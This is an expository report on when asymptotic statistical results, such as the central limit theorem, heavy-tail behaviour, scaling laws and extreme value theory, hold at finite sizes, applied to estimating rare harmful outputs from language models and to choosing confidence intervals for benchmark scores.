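# Whether results about limits hold at the finite scales where AI systems operate

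## What a result about a limit says about a finite case

An asymptotic result describes what some quantity approaches as a size grows without bound. The size might be the number of observations in a sample, the number of items a program has to sort, or the number of parameters in a language model. Statistics, computer science and machine learning rely heavily on these results because behaviour at the limit is usually far simpler than behaviour at any finite size. Real systems are always finite, and an asymptotic result often doesn't establish whether the simple description is already accurate at their size.

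A sequence x_n has the limit x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is some size n₀ beyond which x_n stays within ε of x. The definition doesn't restrict how large n₀ is, so the limit alone doesn't determine how close x_n is to x at any given n. Working that out requires the rate of convergence, which is how fast the gap between x_n and x shrinks as n grows. Gaps of 1/n, 1/√n and 1/ln n all have the limit zero, but the first falls to 0.01 at n = 100, the second at n = 10,000, and the third at an n of about 10^43. The sizes at which the limiting behaviour is not yet an accurate description make up the preasymptotic regime. How far it extends depends on the rate of convergence and on how much accuracy the user needs.

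Suppose one method of solving a problem takes 100n steps and another takes n² steps, where n is the size of the input. The second method takes n/100 times as many steps as the first, and this ratio grows without bound, so the first method needs fewer steps in the limit. At n = 10, though, the first method takes 1,000 steps and the second takes 100. The step counts are equal at n = 100, the crossover scale, and the ranking in the limit holds only above it. Computer scientists usually write the two step counts as O(n) and O(n²), which omits the constant factor of 100 that determines where the crossover falls.

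A limit theorem without a rate implies nothing about any particular finite size. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT or Sample Size*, quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who wrote that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". Geyer gives the example of a rule for estimating an unknown quantity that returns the number 42 for every sample smaller than ten billion, and the standard maximum-likelihood estimate for every larger one. This rule has the same asymptotic properties as the standard one.

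### Averages

Let X_1, X_2 and so on be independent draws from one distribution with mean μ, and let M_n be the average of the first n. By the law of large numbers, M_n converges to μ, which means that for every ε > 0, the probability P(|M_n − μ| > ε) goes to zero as n grows. If the distribution also has a finite variance σ², then by the central limit theorem the distribution of √n(M_n − μ) approaches a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance σ². The standard deviation of M_n is exactly σ/√n at every n, so halving the typical error takes four times as much data. The Gaussian shape is generally an approximation that becomes accurate only when n is large.

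How large n must be depends on what one is averaging. The Berry–Esseen theorem adds a rate to the central limit theorem. At every n, the probability that M_n falls below any given value differs from the Gaussian probability by at most 0.48ρ/(σ³√n), where ρ is the mean of |X − μ|³. For a test of 1,000 questions, about half of which a model answers correctly, the bound is 0.015, so Gaussian error bars are fine. For a failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 answers, the bound at the same sample size is 0.48, which rules out almost nothing, and the approximation is in fact bad. The chance of seeing no failures is 37%, while a Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts 16% of its probability on a negative number of failures.

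### Heavy tails and power laws

Averages behave differently again when a single observation can be enormous. Taleb (2020) gives an example in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. If two strangers' heights add up to 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each, but if their wealth adds up to $36 million, most likely one has about $1,000 and the other has the rest.

The survival function S(x) = P(X > x) is the probability that a quantity X exceeds a given value x. For a Gaussian, the probability of exceeding the mean by 3 standard deviations is 0.00135, and for 6 standard deviations it is about one in a billion, more than a million times smaller. A distribution has a heavy tail if its survival function falls more slowly than any exponential. The most important case is the power-law tail, where S(x) is close to C·x^(−α) for large x, C is a constant and α is the tail exponent. In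 this range, doubling x divides the probability by about 2^α whatever the starting value, and the curve is close to a straight line on log-log axes. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

"For large x" is itself a statement about a limit. Taleb's general definition replaces the constant C with a slowly varying function that approaches a constant only beyond a value called the Karamata point. An exponent estimated from data below that point can be wrong.

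The exponent α of a power-law tail determines which moments are finite. The moment of order p is the expected value of X^p. The first moment is the mean, and the first two determine the variance. For positive X, the moment of order p equals the integral of p·x^(p−1)·S(x) over x from 0 to infinity. With a power-law tail, the integrand behaves like x^(p−1−α) for large x, so the integral is finite exactly when p < α.

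| Tail exponent | Mean | Variance | Consequence for averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| α ≤ 1 | infinite | infinite | the average does not settle |
| 1 < α ≤ 2 | finite | infinite | the law of large numbers holds, slowly; the standard central limit theorem does not |
| 2 < α ≤ 3 | finite | finite | both theorems hold, but the third moment is infinite and the Berry–Esseen bound is unavailable |
| α > 3 | finite | finite | both theorems hold, and the Berry–Esseen bound applies; moments of order α and above are still infinite |

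Some heavy-tailed distributions are not power laws. The lognormal, the distribution of a variable whose logarithm is Gaussian, has finite moments of every order. Taleb points out that it behaves like a thin-tailed distribution when its variance is low and like a very heavy-tailed one when its variance is high.

The law of large numbers holds if the mean exists, but the average can converge too slowly to be useful in practice. One of Taleb's examples is a power law with exponent 1.13, which corresponds to the "80–20" pattern in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth. The typical error of an average then shrinks roughly as n^(−0.115), so halving it takes about 400 times as much data rather than the usual four times.

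When the central limit theorem applies, the distribution of a sum becomes Gaussian near its mean before it does in the tails. Taleb, drawing on work by Bouchaud and Potters and by Sornette, notes that when the variance is finite but higher moments are not, the sum of n observations becomes Gaussian only within about √(n log n) of its mean. The standard deviation of the sum grows as √n, so this band extends roughly √(ln n) standard deviations on each side, which is 3.0 for ten thousand observations and 3.7 for a million. A one-in-a-million event under the Gaussian lies 4.75 standard deviations out. A million observations are therefore plenty for an ordinary confidence interval but too few for a Gaussian estimate of that event's probability.

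Taleb calls the range where n is large but not large enough the "law of medium numbers". His measure kappa, which runs from 0 to 1, grades distributions by how slowly averaging reduces error in that range. He complains that mathematical statistics deals largely with n = 1 and n = ∞. This is a little unfair, because theorems like Berry–Esseen cover finite n, but it reasonably describes what most users of statistics remember.

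### Scaling laws

Power laws have another role in AI, as descriptions of how models improve. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss as a function of its size, its data or its training compute. The loss is the average penalty for the model's predictions of each token, a word or piece of a word, and lower is better. A common form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The positive constants A and B set how much loss is due to limited size and limited data, and the positive exponents a and b set how fast those two parts shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss floor, the loss that no amount of scale removes. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from past training runs, and their estimates are open to dispute.

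The limit depends on which quantities grow. If model size N goes to infinity while dataset size D stays fixed, the loss approaches E + B/D^b. It approaches E only if D also goes to infinity. The statement "loss approaches a floor as models grow" is therefore incomplete without information about how the amount of data changed.

An example with illustrative round numbers shows how a finite range can mislead. Suppose data is unlimited, E = 1.7, A = 400 and a = 1/3. A model with a million parameters then has a loss of 5.7, one with a billion has 2.1, and one with a trillion has 1.74. The local exponent, which is the slope of the loss curve on log-log axes at a given scale, has a magnitude of about 0.23 at a million parameters and about 0.06 at a billion. Extending a straight line on those axes from the slope at a million parameters gives a forecast loss of about 1.1 at a billion, which is below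 the floor of 1.7. The forecast fails even though the formula is simple and exact, because the floor is hard to see in the small runs.

### Why the gap is wide for AI systems

Developers choose the design of a large training run partly from pilot runs that are orders of magnitude smaller, because trying every option at full size would be too expensive. They also use an evaluation set, the inputs they test before release, to decide whether a model is safe to release. The deployment set, the inputs the model receives after release, is usually far larger. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployment at billions of queries a day.

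Usage figures support the second number. By mid-2025, more than 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. In September 2026, OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Denar's *„ChatGPT“ го користат повеќе од 1,2 милијарди луѓе неделно*. If messages per user had stayed the same, that would mean over 4 billion messages a day.

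Suppose each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output. A test of 1,000 queries will produce no harmful outputs 99.9% of the time. If the same model is then released and gets 2.5 billion queries of the same kind a day, it will produce about 2,500 harmful outputs a day.

Scale can also reverse a comparison, much as in the toy case. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several openly available models. When they took one answer per request, choosing the most likely token at each step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew answers at random, Llama looked safer than Qwen with few samples, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. With 10,000 samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to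 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

One way to bridge such gaps is to extrapolate from the riskiest test queries. Jones and colleagues do this with extreme value theory, the theory of the largest values in a sample. But that theory also rests on limit theorems, and Jones and colleagues warn that an evaluation set might be too small to capture the extreme tail.

### Two opposite errors

Using a limit too early is the more familiar mistake, and it is easy to make even in careful work. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. They approximate the chance of at least one harmful output, 1 − (1 − ε)^n, by nε, which equals 1. That approximation becomes accurate as nε goes to zero, but at nε = 1 the true probability is about 63%. The error doesn't affect their argument, and one harmful output a day is the correct average,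 but a reader who relied on the footnote would think a harmful output was certain every day.

A limit can describe a finite sample accurately, so it is also a mistake to dismiss limits just because every real sample is finite. Geyer complains that many statisticians have done this and concluded that asymptotics are "bunk". As a counterexample, he describes simulations he and Møller ran of a Strauss process, a model of scattered points in which close neighbours are unusually rare. Their parameter estimates looked very close to Gaussian, the limiting distribution, even though the best theorems they could find covered only cases where the points hardly influenced each other, and theirs was not such a case. On Geyer's account, the estimates are nearly Gaussian because the log-likelihood, the function that scores how well each parameter value fits the data, is nearly quadratic with nearly constant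 curvature. One can check this for the model and data at hand without taking a limit.

In another of his examples, he fitted a genetic model to 500 related individuals to estimate how much of the variation in a trait is heritable, and found that the standard asymptotic confidence interval needed a correction for bias. With 2,000 individuals, the bias problem disappeared and the correction could not improve on the asymptotic answer. He found this using a parametric bootstrap, which involves fitting the model, using it to simulate many data sets of the same size as the real one, and seeing how the estimates from those data sets vary.

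Geyer calls simulation the only practical way to check whether asymptotics works. This seems too strong for simple averages, where a line of arithmetic with a bound like Berry–Esseen sometimes settles the matter. He has a point about more complicated estimates; Le Cam conceded that the bounds he could derive were often too crude to use. But simulation describes the fitted model, and a model with the wrong tail will produce falsely reassuring simulations. The blog essay *The Puzzle of Asymptotic Argument* suggests treating an asymptotic framework as a model of what happens in finite samples that keeps the important features and drops the rest. This seems about right, and it means the framework needs testing like any other model.

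### Checks for a claim about a limit

1. What grows, and what stays fixed? More queries, more parameters and more training data are different limits, and when two sizes grow together the answer can depend on their ratio.
2. What converges? The law of large numbers concerns the average. It gives no assurance about the largest observation, which keeps growing with the sample if the distribution has no upper end.
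3. How fast does it converge? The best answer is a bound that holds at every n. Failing that, a simulation at the actual size will do. With neither, the theorem only suggests what to try.
4. Where does the real system stand? This takes two numbers in the same units, the system's size and the size at which the limiting description becomes good enough. In the toy case they are n and 100.
5. Does the claim concern the centre or the tail? Evidence that a Gaussian fits the middle 99% of outcomes is nearly silent on the one-in-a-million case.
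6. What observation would refute it? "This holds once n is large enough" survives every experiment, because its defender can always reply that n was too small. "The loss at a billion parameters will be within 0.05 of 2.1" can turn out false.

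## Deciding whether an average can be trusted

The usual error bar on an average assumes that the average is close to Gaussian. That assumption can fail because n is too small for the distribution in question, because the user cares about errors much rarer than the ones an error bar covers, or because the observations aren't independent. Before choosing an interval, it is sensible to bound the error of the normal approximation, then decide whether the question concerns the centre of the distribution or its tails. If the observations might be heavy-tailed, the next step before choosing an interval is to measure how fast the average's error shrinks as n grows.

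### Bounding the error of the normal approximation

The Berry–Esseen bound on the error of the normal approximation has the form Cρ/(σ³√n), where ρ is the mean of |X − μ|³. Carl-Gustav Esseen showed in 1956 that C can't be smaller than about 0.41. Irina Shevtsova proved the bound with C just under 0.47, the smallest value so far.

Suppose a model fails each question independently with probability p. Then σ² = p(1 − p) and ρ = p(1 − p)[p² + (1 − p)²], so the bound is

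0.47 × [p² + (1 − p)²] / √(np(1 − p))

For a failure rate of 1%, one can compare this with the true largest error, which comes directly from the binomial distribution.

| Questions | Expected failures | Bound | True largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.046 | 0.027 |

A single expected failure is far too few for the approximation to be reliable, as in the earlier one-in-1,000 example. With 10,000 questions, the approximation is good enough for most purposes.

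When the failure rate p is small, the bound is close to 0.47/√(np), which depends only on np, the expected number of failures. A test with a million questions and a failure rate of one in 10,000 therefore has about the same bound as a test with 10,000 questions and a failure rate of 1%, since each has 100 expected failures. Lowering the bound to 0.01 takes about 2,200 expected failures.

For pass/fail scores, ρ can be calculated from p. For a quantity with no upper limit, such as the money lost in each failure, the analyst has to estimate ρ from data. If the data are heavy-tailed, the estimate is poor because a few observations dominate it. Taleb reports that in 56 years of data on the S&P 500 share index, one observation accounts for 79% of the sum of the fourth powers. The estimate of ρ uses the sum of the third powers, which is less sensitive to extreme observations but has the same weakness.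 If one observation makes up a large part of that sum, the calculated bound is unreliable.

### The centre settles before the tails

The Berry–Esseen bound limits the absolute error in a probability, so it is nearly useless for small probabilities. In the 10,000-question test, the chance of 140 or more failures is about 1 in 12,000, but the normal approximation gives about 1 in 34,000. Both are far below the bound of 0.046, which would also allow a true chance of 1 in 25.

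Here the approximation is wrong by a factor of three, which may be tolerable for some uses. The size of the error depends on the distribution of the individual observations. The uniform distribution, in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, is about the best case. Taleb plots the distribution of the sum of three uniform draws, and it is already a well-formed bell. A direct calculation puts the largest error of the normal approximation at about 0.01. But the sum can never exceed 3, while the matching Gaussian puts 0.13% of its probability above 3.

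The Pareto distribution, a one-sided power law that starts at a minimum value, is at the other extreme. Taleb's plots for a Pareto with tail exponent 2 are still visibly skewed after 1,000 draws. This distribution has infinite variance, but it is exactly at the border with finite variance, and its sums eventually become Gaussian when rescaled by √(n log n) instead of √n. The exponential distribution falls between these cases. Taleb judges that it converges more slowly than the uniform, but well enough.

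When draws have a power-law tail and finite variance, the Gaussian approximation for their sum works near the mean but fails far above it, and the point where it fails can be estimated. A sum of n draws can end up far above its mean because many draws are each a little high, which has a roughly Gaussian probability, or because one draw is enormous, which has a probability of about n times the chance that a single draw is that large. At z standard deviations above the mean, the Gaussian probability falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). With tail exponent α, the single-draw probability falls only as z^(−α) and is proportional to n^(1−α/2). The two are about equal when z is near √((α − 2) ln n), and beyond that point a single enormous draw is the more likely cause.

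For α = 3 this gives √(ln n) standard deviations, which is the Gaussian zone that Bouchaud and Potters describe. The zone widens slowly because each further step outwards divides the Gaussian probability by a larger factor than the last, so even a big reduction in the single-draw probability moves the border only a little.

The Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is a good test case. It is symmetric and bell-shaped, with tail exponent 3. Its single-draw probability is close to 0.21/(z³√n), and the table lists the ratio of this to the Gaussian probability.

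| Standard deviations above the mean | 10,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 59 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

At three standard deviations the Gaussian is accurate in both columns, so an ordinary error bar is safe. At six, it understates the risk by a factor of about 10,000 with ten thousand draws and about 1,000 with a million, so a hundred times as much data reduces the discrepancy only tenfold. The border, where the ratio is 1, moves from 4.0 standard deviations to 4.6. Both are about one standard deviation further out than √(ln n), which leaves out the constants. Anyone who needs the probability of an extreme total should estimate the tail directly rather than rely on more data to make the Gaussian accurate there.

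### Measuring how fast averaging helps

Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, builds kappa, his measure of how slowly averaging reduces error, from the mean absolute deviation. Let S_n be the sum of n independent draws and let M(n) be the mean of |S_n − E(S_n)|. Kappa between 1 and n is the number κ that satisfies

M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2−κ)), or equivalently κ = 2 − ln n / ln(M(n)/M(1))

For a Gaussian, M(n) grows as √n, so κ = 0. If M(n) grew as fast as n, averaging would not reduce the deviation and κ would be 1. Taleb uses the mean absolute deviation because it exists whenever the mean does, whereas the standard deviation can be infinite or, when finite, very unstable in samples.

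His table gives these values, among others:

| Tail exponent | Pareto, 2 draws | Pareto, 30 draws | Pareto, 100 draws | Student-t, 2 draws | Student-t, 30 draws | Student-t, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.724 | 0.650 | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.609 | 0.587 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.484 | 0.449 | 0.465 | 0.387 | 0.352 |
| 3 | 0.465 | 0.325 | 0.281 | 0.290 | 0.191 | 0.159 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.253 | 0.211 | 0.209 | 0.126 | 0.093 |

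Taleb's rule of thumb is that the normal approximation is highly unreliable when kappa is above 0.15. By this rule, a Pareto distribution with exponent 4 still fails after 100 draws, although its variance is finite. A Student-t distribution with the same exponent passes after 30, so the tail exponent alone doesn't determine how well averaging works.

The rule needs some care, because kappa measured from a single draw never quite forgets that draw. For a failure rate of 1%, kappa between 1 and 10,000 questions works out at 0.46, three times the threshold, even though the largest error of the normal approximation is by then only 0.027. Between 5,000 and 10,000 questions, kappa is practically zero. (A pass/fail score is also outside the class of single-peaked distributions for which Taleb designed the measure.)

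The same thing happens with the Student-t. Its M(n)/M(1) approaches √(πn/2), so the typical error soon falls at the ordinary 1/√n rate. Kappa approaches zero only as 0.90/ln n, because the constant √(π/2) keeps affecting it for so long. Taleb gives π²/4 instead of 0.90, which doesn't follow from his formula for M(n), and he treats this slow decline as the speed at which the average becomes Gaussian. He is right that a million draws don't make the far tail Gaussian, but kappa is poor evidence for it. Calculating kappa between, say, n/2 and n is a better way to tell whether further data will help.

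### Checking the equivalent sample sizes

Taleb also uses kappa to calculate how many heavy-tailed observations give an average with the same typical error as n_g Gaussian ones, assuming both kinds have the same mean absolute deviation. His best-known figures, both too high, are that it takes 120 observations from a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, or 543 from a Pareto with exponent 3, to match 30 Gaussian ones.

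By the definition of kappa, the mean absolute error of an average is M(n)/n = M(1)·n^(−(1−κ)/(2−κ)). For Gaussian observations it is M(1)/√n_g. Setting the two equal gives

n = n_g^((2−κ)/(2(1−κ)))

Taleb's shortcut, n_g^(1/(1−κ)), inflates the answer whenever κ is above zero, because its exponent is larger than the one his definition gives. He also uses the κ for 2 draws, which is higher than the κ for 30 and inflates the answer further. The corrected rows below are this report's recalculations from his definition and table.

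| Observations needed to match 30 Gaussian ones | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Pareto, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Taleb's published figures | 120 | 543 |
| His shortcut, with kappa for 30 draws | 67 | 154 |
| Formula from the definition, with kappa for 30 draws | 45 | 68 |
| Most that could ever be needed | about 74 | about 114 |

The last row doesn't use kappa. By Jensen's inequality, a mean absolute deviation is never larger than the standard deviation. The typical error of the average is therefore at most σ/√n, so n_g(σ/M(1))² observations are always enough. The factor (σ/M(1))² is 2.47 for the Student-t and 3.80 for the Pareto, and the published figures exceed the resulting limits. For the Student-t, Taleb also gives an exact formula for M(n), which yields 44, very close to the 45 from kappa. A smaller discrepancy is that his shortcut gives 577, not 543, with the Pareto kappa of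 0.465 in his own table.

The 2020 edition of Taleb's book repeats the figures 120 and 543, and the claim that the "80–20" Pareto, with an exponent of about 1.14, needs more than a billion times as many observations as a Gaussian. With kappa at its limiting value of 0.86, the corrected formula gives roughly a million observations to match 30 Gaussian ones, while the shortcut gives about 35 billion. At finite sample sizes, kappa is somewhat higher than its limit, so the true number is probably a few million.

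Much of Taleb's argument holds. Needing a few million observations to match the accuracy of 30 Gaussian ones is still impractical in most applications. Finite variance doesn't make a distribution behave like a Gaussian at n = 30, and the Pareto does need more data than the Student-t with the same exponent. But when the variance is well within the finite range, matching the Gaussian's typical error takes only modestly more data. In large samples, it takes 1.57 times as many observations for the Student-t and 2.42 times as many for the Pareto. The much larger danger with these two distributions is in the probabilities of extreme totals, which barely affect the mean absolute deviation.

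### Choosing an interval for a benchmark score

Most benchmark scores for language models are averages of zeros and ones, which can't have heavy tails. When such an average is unreliable, the usual reason is that the benchmark has too few questions or the model fails too few of them.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard approach, which treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. The score then estimates a skill, and the error bar describes how much the score would vary with other questions. For a score p̂ on n independent pass/fail questions, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), and the 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors. Miller recommends this method for any benchmark with "a large number of questions" but doesn't say how many that is.

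Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 sets of results at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true accuracy. With 100 questions, coverage of the nominal 95% intervals was 92.5%, and it was lower with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, also had coverage below the nominal level.

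The 92.5% coverage is an average over all accuracies, most of which are far from 0 and 1. Coverage is much lower for a model that fails 1% of the time. The table gives each method's 95% interval after one failure in 100 questions, and its exact coverage when the true failure rate is 1%.

| Method | Interval after 1 failure in 100 | Coverage at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error (central limit theorem) | −1.0% to 3.0% | 63% |
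| Wilson | 0.2% to 5.4% | 92% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.03% to 5.4% | 98% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.2% to 5.4% | 92% |

The standard interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper end is too low. Most of its shortfall in coverage comes from the 37% of tests that produce no failures, where the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. Bowyer and colleagues found both defects in real results, including a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions.

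The three alternatives are easy to compute. The standard interval uses the standard error at the observed rate p̂. The Wilson interval uses the standard error that would apply if p were the true rate, and includes every p for which p̂ lies within 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) of p. The Clopper–Pearson interval includes every rate that an exact binomial test wouldn't reject, which guarantees at least the stated coverage but usually makes the interval wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely. After s failures in n questions, the rate has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point.

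Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method had an advantage in their main experiment because it assumes the same uniform distribution from which they drew the true accuracies, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals could be too wide in small samples, though this problem soon disappeared with more data. Clopper–Pearson seems the better choice where missing the true failure rate would have serious consequences, because its guarantee holds for every true rate, not just on average.

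The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept the standard interval for thousands of questions, but they decline to name a size at which it becomes safe. One of Miller's fictional models scores 83.6% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems. Its standard interval is 77.9% to 89.3% and its Wilson interval is 77.2% to 88.5%, so the choice makes very little difference. With a failure rate of 1% and 10,000 questions, the standard interval's coverage is also about 95%. But when it misses, it lies entirely below the true failure rate about twice as often as it lies entirely above it, and underestimating failures is the worse error in a safety test. Since the Wilson interval is no harder to compute, there isn't much reason to use the standard one for pass/fail scores at any size.

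### When the questions are not independent

All of these intervals assume that the questions are independent draws. Many benchmarks violate this assumption because they contain several questions about one passage or many problems generated from one template. The resulting errors can be far larger than any caused by a non-Gaussian shape.

Let ρ now stand for the correlation between the scores on two questions from the same source. With m questions from each source, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent questions. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. If ρ = 0 the variance is unchanged, and if ρ = 1 all the questions from a source give only as much information as one question.

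*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measures how much less reliable a test score becomes when many problems share a template. It uses GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template has many variants. A small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered the problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from the results. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were 10 variants of each of 10 templates. The standard confidence interval stayed about equally wide, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

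The correlation within templates was about 0.74, which makes the design effect 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7. The 100 problems therefore gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of variants from those 10 templates would reduce the standard deviation by less than 2%. The average would converge only to the model's score on those 10 templates.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds the products of deviations for every pair of questions from the same source. In his results for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The benchmark is therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

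Clustered standard errors also rely on a limit theorem, which holds as the number of sources grows. In simulations with small samples, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals still had too little coverage. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster reached the right coverage at every sample size. Qiu found the same problem. Resampling whole templates gave 93% coverage with 20 templates but 85% with 10. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks from 12 code repositories, resampling repositories gave 53% coverage when the tasks came from two repositories and zero when they came from one, which left nothing to resample.

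Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from other data, such as a pilot or earlier models' published results, and multiplying the width of the standard interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For GSM-Symbolic he used a pilot on 15 other original questions, and coverage on the concentrated tests rose to between 93% and 98%. On SWE-bench Verified the correlation within repositories was only about 0.04, so concentration mattered less, though 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much information as 26 random ones.

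The correction worked less well for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Qiu found that with 10 templates, the widened intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. He suggests that the pilot was too small to estimate the correlation for this less direct measure. A correction that works for average accuracy therefore needs a separate check before it is used for a best-of-many or worst-of-many score.

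Repeated answers to one question are also a cluster. In an example where question difficulty is uniform, Miller shows that averaging K answers per question multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. Four answers per question halve the variance, but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Counting all the answers as independent observations would understate the remaining variance.

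### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, the best approach is usually to take the difference between their scores on each question and to put an interval on the average difference. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, and this shared variation cancels. The variance falls by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are the two models' expected scores on a question. In Miller's example with a correlation of 0.5, the saving is half the variance. (He puts it at a third, but his own formula gives a half.)

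Small samples are still a problem when one takes differences. Bowyer and colleagues simulated pairs of models with correlated answers and found that all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried had too little coverage when there were few questions. They recommend a Bayesian model of the paired answers. A simpler substitute is to draw from each model's Beta distribution separately and take the differences, which ignores the pairing and so usually gives a wider interval. This unpaired version is the one to use if only the two overall scores are public.

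## Estimating a tail and reading beyond the largest observation

Counting can't give the probability of a value larger than any on record, because the count is zero. An analyst has to fit a curve to the largest observations and extend it past them. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) note in their review of such methods, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, that any statistical guarantee in a region without data needs an extra assumption. Extreme value theory makes the fairly mild assumption that, far enough out, the tail has one of three shapes. But even a sample of millions may not extend far enough for this to hold.

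### The two limit theorems

Let M_n be the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. Suppose that subtracting some constant b_n from M_n, and dividing by some positive constant a_n, gives a quantity whose distribution approaches a limit that isn't a single point. Fisher and Tippett in 1928, and Gnedenko with a full proof in 1943, showed that up to a choice of units the limit must have the form

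P((M_n − b_n)/a_n ≤ x) → exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

The number ξ is the shape parameter. To use this theorem, analysts divide a record into blocks, such as years, and fit the formula to the largest value in each block.

Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved a companion theorem in the 1970s about excesses over a threshold u. Under the same condition, there is a scale σ(u) such that, as u approaches the upper end of the distribution,

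P(X − u > x·σ(u), given that X > u) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)

The right-hand side is the survival function of the generalised Pareto distribution, and ξ is the same number in both theorems. Thresholds usually make better use of the data than block maxima, because they keep every value above the threshold instead of only the largest in each block.

| Shape | Type | Tail | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ > 0 | Fréchet | power law with tail exponent α = 1/ξ | Pareto, Student-t |
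| ξ = 0 | Gumbel | lighter than any power law | exponential, Gaussian, lognormal |
| ξ < 0 | Weibull | stops at a finite upper end | uniform |

For ξ = 0, the two limits become exp(−e^(−x)) and e^(−x).

The theorems assume independent draws from a single distribution, and they assume that a limit exists. Engelke and colleagues say that a large majority of well-known distributions have one. The exceptions include the Poisson distribution, whose maxima are always whole numbers, and distributions with tails as heavy as 1/ln x. The first assumption holds less often in practice. Extreme values often arrive in clusters, so 50 large observations may come from only 20 separate events, and a system that changes every few months doesn't generate draws from one distribution.

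### How slowly the limit can arrive

For a Pareto distribution, excesses follow the generalised Pareto formula exactly at every threshold. The formula for the maximum of n Pareto draws is wrong by at most about 0.27/n, so a hundred draws are enough for it to be accurate.

The Gaussian converges much more slowly. Peter Hall proved in 1979 that with well-chosen constants, the largest error of the Gumbel formula lies between c₁/ln n and c₂/ln n, and that no other choice of a_n and b_n improves on this rate. *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (Lei, Ma and Tian, 2025) reports that c₂ is at most 3 when n is large. Since ln(n²) is 2 ln n, halving the error requires squaring n. A direct calculation with Hall's constants gives a largest error of 0.026 for a million draws and 0.012 for a trillion. Fisher and Tippett had already written that the Gaussian approaches its limit "with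 extreme slowness", and *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013) credits Hall with making this remark precise.

Most textbooks use simpler constants than Hall's, but convergence with them is even slower. Lei and colleagues show that with these constants, the largest error approaches (ln ln n)²/(16e·ln n). At a million draws this formula gives 0.011, while the true error is 0.031. The formula is too low because it is itself a limit, and at this sample size the terms it omits add up to more than the term it includes.

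*Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) breaks the approximation into steps to find where this error comes from. Treating the number of very large draws as a Poisson count adds an error of only about (ln n)/n. Replacing the Gaussian tail with the simpler expression φ(y)/y, where φ is the Gaussian density, adds 1/ln n, and the final change of scale adds (ln ln n)²/ln n. The number of rare events is therefore easy to approximate accurately, and nearly all of the error comes from simplifying the shape of the tail.

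A "penultimate" approximation reduces the error by using a shape parameter suited to the actual n instead of its limiting value. Let h(x) be the survival function divided by the density. Lugrin, Davison and Tawn (2019), in *Penultimate analysis of the conditional multivariate extremes tail model*, explain that the limiting shape is the slope of h far out in the tail. The shape for a given n, ξ_n, is the slope of h at the level that one draw in n exceeds. For the Gaussian, ξ_n is about −1/(2 ln n), and using it instead of zero reduces the error from order 1/ln n to order 1/(ln n)².

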